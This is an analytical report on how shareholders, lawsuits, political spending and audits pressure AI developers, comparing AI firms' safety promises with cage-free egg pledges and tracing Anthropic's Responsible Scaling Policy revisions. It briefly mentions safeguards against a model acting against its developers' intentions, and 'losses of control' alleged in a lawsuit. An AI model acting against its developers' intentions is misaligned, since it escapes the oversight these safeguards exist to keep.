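Shareholders have tried to influence AI policy more directly, with little success. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism* says that large investors such as the Church of England have pressed technology companies on AI but have failed because of the companies' unusual voting arrangements. In 2024, proposals asking Meta and Alphabet to report on misinformation from generative AI won about 17% and 18% of the vote. At Meta, this implies support from roughly two-fifths of the votes Zuckerberg didn't control. Both proposals asked only for reports, and neither concerned catastrophic risk.

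Getting a proposal to a vote has also become less predictable. Companies used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether they could exclude a proposal, but in November 2025 the SEC largely stopped giving its view. Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) found that companies then tried to exclude about half as many proposals as the year before, apparently because they feared lawsuits. The number of proposals filed fell by as much as 47%, but the number voted on fell by only about 12%.

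Proponents with good lawyers did fairly well. New York City pension funds reached a settlement that put their proposal on AT&T's ballot, where it won 28.7% of the vote. The animal rights group PETA did the same at PepsiCo, where its proposal won 9%. Axon settled a lawsuit by agreeing to disclose its political spending, so the proponent in that case won a concession without a vote. A small AI safety group would probably find it hard to pay for such a lawsuit.

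Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gives advocates some new options, such as submitting shareholder proposals. Under the usual federal rule, a shareholder must first hold $25,000 of stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. People who bought at the listing would therefore have to wait until at least November 2027, and the founders could then outvote them.

A lawsuit may be more useful. Delaware lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. A wealthy advocate could afford that much stock, but the law gives directors a lot of discretion, so the suit would probably be hard to win unless the directors had ignored the mission altogether. Anthropic also warned investors about catastrophic risks, which makes it harder for investors to claim that the company hid the danger.

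In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions," Basu reports. If that was the real reason, he evidently thought public investors might make such decisions harder. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay didn't free it from investors or show that it was willing to do without their money.

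Many investors want companies to adopt AI faster. Dixon, Ryan and colleagues describe investor campaigns aimed at companies that use AI in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*. In February 2026, the hedge fund Starboard Value told TripAdvisor to adopt AI more quickly. In March, Irenic Capital told Snap that AI "can and should replace many existing roles," and a month later Snap announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. Snap may have already planned this, so, as with a concession that follows a protest, it is unclear whether the pressure caused it.

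Those companies are customers or potential customers of frontier developers, not frontier developers themselves. Investors who push them to adopt AI increase demand for better models, which raises the cost of a pause. The investors who made their funding conditional on OpenAI's restructuring had more direct influence, and they wanted fewer restrictions on profit.

### How companies push back

Developers can also use courts and politicians against their critics. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also signed Not For Private Gain's statement, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him the papers at home. He said OpenAI wanted private messages about SB 53, which had little obvious connection to Musk.

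OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas by noting that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Bonta in May, writing that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall." The suspicion that Musk was involved had some basis, since he had once funded the Future of Life Institute, another group OpenAI subpoenaed. But critics can agree with Musk on one legal question without working for him, and wanting to know who funds them doesn't explain why OpenAI requested messages about a state bill.

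The subpoenas burdened their recipients even if OpenAI learned nothing from them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the group because of the dispute. The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI's reputation among its own staff. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

Companies and their executives have more money for elections than their critics do. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its supporters say that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political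 committees, including one for California.

This spending can discourage legislators it never targets, because they can see what happened to Bores. Some industry money goes to the other side, however. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

That support has exposed Anthropic to the charge of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Axios reported that he repeated the charge in late 2026, when Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

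The charge of regulatory capture is weak against the state laws, because their main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so exempt the start-ups that capture would normally hurt. The charge is more plausible against limits on development. If every company had to wait 90 days between major models, the leaders might find it easier to stay ahead. Amodei could sincerely want the delay for safety and still benefit from it, so legislators would do better to ask how the rule would affect smaller rivals than to guess at his motives.

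## Audits of whether companies keep their promises

Protesters, attorneys general and the White House have all obtained promises from AI developers. A promise is weak evidence of influence, because a company can promise what it already planned to do, or promise something and never do it. The company also has to do little until the promise falls due, and by then the people who demanded it may be working on something else. A company may also drop a promise it has kept for years, as Google did when it deleted its weapons pledge.

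### Good news after a boycott

Some companies respond to critics by talking about something else. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. They counted the press releases each company issued about its good works, such as disaster relief or support for schools, in the six months before the boycott was announced and the six months after. They did the same for 221 companies of similar size and reputation that did not face the boycott.

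The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.4 press releases about good works to 3.4, while the other companies' average fell slightly. After adjusting for how many other press releases the companies issued, the increase was roughly 58% relative to the other companies. Companies also publicized more good works when newspapers wrote more about the boycott.

McDonnell and King interpret this as image repair. The companies did not issue more press releases of other kinds, so they weren't just talking more in general. None of the releases after a boycott mentioned it, which let a company look virtuous without admitting that the boycotters had a point. The typical release was no more likely to announce a donation than before, and the donations were no larger.

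However, there were more releases, so the total donations companies announced may still have grown. McDonnell and King didn't check whether the companies were doing more good or only publicizing more of it. A series of posts about curing diseases just after an AI developer's safety scandal suggests that the criticism hurt, but not that the developer changed anything its critics complained about.

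### Cage-free eggs

The best-documented promises to activists concern chickens. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that more than 2,750 companies have pledged to stop using or selling eggs from caged hens. Campaigners probably caused many of these pledges. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* describes a 2018 review by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, which found that many large companies made pledges right after campaigns against them, and that new pledges stopped when the campaigns did.

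The campaigners also do most of the monitoring. The Open Wing Alliance, a network of 95 animal groups, publishes an annual count, and a database called Chicken Watch tracks the pledges. Monitors read companies' public reports, ask suppliers what they sell to those companies, or use third-party audits. Campaigners have some reason to count generously, since the pledges are their main achievement, but they also need to identify companies that have fallen behind.

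By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. But more than 1,000 pledges were due in 2025, and by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025.

The 64% includes the older pledges, so the rate for pledges due in 2025 must be much lower. If half of the pledges had been due in 2025 and companies had fulfilled 93% of the rest, the rate for 2025 would be 35%. Companies that could switch easily may have chosen earlier deadlines, and those with 2025 deadlines had less time afterward to catch up. An auditor who stopped in the summer of 2025 would have concluded that companies almost always keep their promises. AI developers' record on their first, easiest promises could be misleading in the same way.

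Companies have done far worse on the Better Chicken Commitment, a harder promise about chickens raised for meat. It requires more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 6% of the pledges due by the end of 2025, and 76% of the companies had not publicly reported their progress. The commitment is newer than the egg campaign, which explains some of the difference. But producers particularly resist the slower-growing breeds because those breeds cost more, as the bargaining models would predict.

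Auditors can check companies' cage-free egg pledges against the share of hens kept cage-free. About 46% of American hens are now cage-free, up from 6% in 2015 by Faunalytics' figures, although other campaigners put the starting point at about 13%. Laws in ten states account for some of the increase. After adjusting for such laws, a study of 44 countries still linked each new corporate pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share. The pledges therefore seem to have changed how farmers keep hens, even though many companies missed their deadlines.

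#### What happens to companies that default

Companies that don't want to keep a pledge can postpone it, narrow it, delete it or stop reporting on it. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their cage-free egg policies and missed their 2025 deadlines. Kraft Heinz had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025, but its September 2026 policy covers only North America and Europe. *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a campaigners' press release, reports that 99.2% of the hotel company IHG's American hotels met its commitment in 2025, while none of its hotels in Greater China did.

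Outsiders can sometimes test a company's excuse. Target said that cage-free eggs were too expensive for families. In *Crunch time for cage-free*, Bollard and Buckland (2025) found that a Target in Chicago charged $4.69 for its cheapest dozen cage-free eggs and $2.99 for caged ones. In neighboring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Cage-free eggs cost producers only 19 cents more per dozen, so most of the price difference was apparently Target's choice. Bollard and Buckland wrote this for Open Philanthropy, which funds cage-free campaigns, but anyone could have checked the prices.

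The usual penalty for breaking a promise is another campaign. Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, had promised to be cage-free by the end of 2025, according to *Grocery stores are why we don't have a lot more cage-free eggs*. It postponed the deadline to 2032. After a year of pressure, the company agreed to set benchmarks every two years and report annually, according to Greene (2026) in *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition*, but it kept the 2032 deadline. The second campaign won a promise that was easier to check but due seven years later than the original.

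### The 2023 White House commitments

AI developers have also made many promises, but auditors can't check them by counting something physical. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether each company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave and whether it had a program to detect employees who might steal its technology.

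Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the other answers by discussing them with their colleagues. A company got a point only if its own publications through the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The companies did best on labeling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. But half of them got full points because they made no models that produce sound or images. The average for the other eight was about 84%.

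The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%.

A company could score zero on a promise it had kept. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. A point can be misleading too, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that undermined it. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

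High scores also don't show that the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, and Wang, Huang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better. To measure the promises' effect, an auditor would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

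### Seoul, a watchdog and a report card

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four others joined them later. METR's list of published frameworks eventually included 12 of the 20 companies, including all five of the best-known American frontier developers. In February, xAI had only a draft, which covered unspecified future models. The company planned to finish it within three months, but the Midas Project pointed out in May that xAI had missed that deadline. xAI published a final version in August.

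Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder than checking whether it has one. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that under the framework this classification required safeguards in case the model itself acted against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

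OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The two sides disagreed mainly about what OpenAI had promised, much as PauseAI and Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Advocates who negotiate a promise could avoid some of these disputes by writing down in advance what would count as breaking it.

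The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, has outside experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index. The grades are much harsher than the White House scores:

| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D |
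| xAI | Did not sign | D |

The experts judged whether each company's safety measures were good enough, not whether it kept its promises, so a company that keeps modest promises can still get a mediocre grade. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that is much more capable than people. When the institute published an earlier edition in July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that it did not take all of the company's safety work into account. That objection is reasonable for any audit based on public information, but outsiders can't give a company credit for work they can't see.

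### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

An auditor can also follow one company's promise over several years. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be and assigned safeguards to each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

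In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version described more precisely which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, but raised the maximum time between routine tests from three months to six. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid rushed testing. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. The lapse was trivial, but outsiders would probably never have found out about it on their own.

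The policy faced a more serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It released the model with the next level of safeguards, including filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft. About a week earlier, it had changed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticized Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before it took effect. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but a standard only weakly binds a company that can revise it days before having to meet it.

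In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company also argued that test results often left it unclear how dangerous a model was, and that it could not implement the strongest safeguards without help from governments and the rest of the industry. Instead, it committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks, setting public safety goals and seeking outside reviews in some cases. METR's 2026 reviews examined reports of this kind.

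Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that once clear thresholds were gone, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about competitors also applied in 2023, when it made the promise. The 2024 version already reserved the right to weaken safeguards if a reckless competitor got ahead. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise as that situation was becoming more likely.

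Anthropic later made the costly decision to delay its next model, even though it had already withdrawn the promise that might have required a delay. Anyone who read only the policy would have expected the company to become less willing to slow down.

### One promise at four levels

Anthropic's promise about dangerous weapons shows what evidence each level of the outcome scale requires:

| Level | What Anthropic did or could do | Evidence needed |
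|---|---|---|
| A reply | Say that it takes the risk of biological weapons seriously | A public statement |
| A promise | Commit to stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, as it did in 2023 | The policy and every later version of it |
| A changed practice | Put the safeguards in place, as it said it did in 2025 | Outside attempts to get past the filters, and an inspection of its security |
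| A change that costs money or speed | Hold back a model until its safeguards are ready | The planned release date from before the tests, compared with the actual one |

The filters would be a symbolic response if users could easily get around them, or if Anthropic turned them off for important customers without good reason. Outsiders can test the public filters, but they need Anthropic's help to inspect its security or see what it gives particular customers.

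Even if the filters work, Anthropic might have added them without the promise. OpenAI introduced similar safeguards for its ChatGPT agent two months later, but it had also made promises in its own framework, so comparing the two companies can't show whether the promises or the shared danger led to the safeguards. Engineering plans from before September 2023 would help answer this, as would messages in which managers discussed releasing Opus 4 without the filters and decided that the policy ruled it out.

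Developers rarely publish such records, so public audits measure disclosure better than conduct. An auditor who scored only what OpenAI published could easily have missed most of the losses of control described in California's lawsuit. Such an audit can even reward secrecy, because a company that admits it ran a test late may score worse than one that says nothing and gets the benefit of the doubt.

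Advocates can reduce this problem by asking for a way to check a promise when they ask for the promise itself. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done and what they changed because of it. An advocate could also ask for a dated record of the company's current practice, advance notice of any change to the policy, and an outside inspector with access to the relevant records. If a company agrees to the promise but refuses all of these, the advocate should probably treat it as only a promise.
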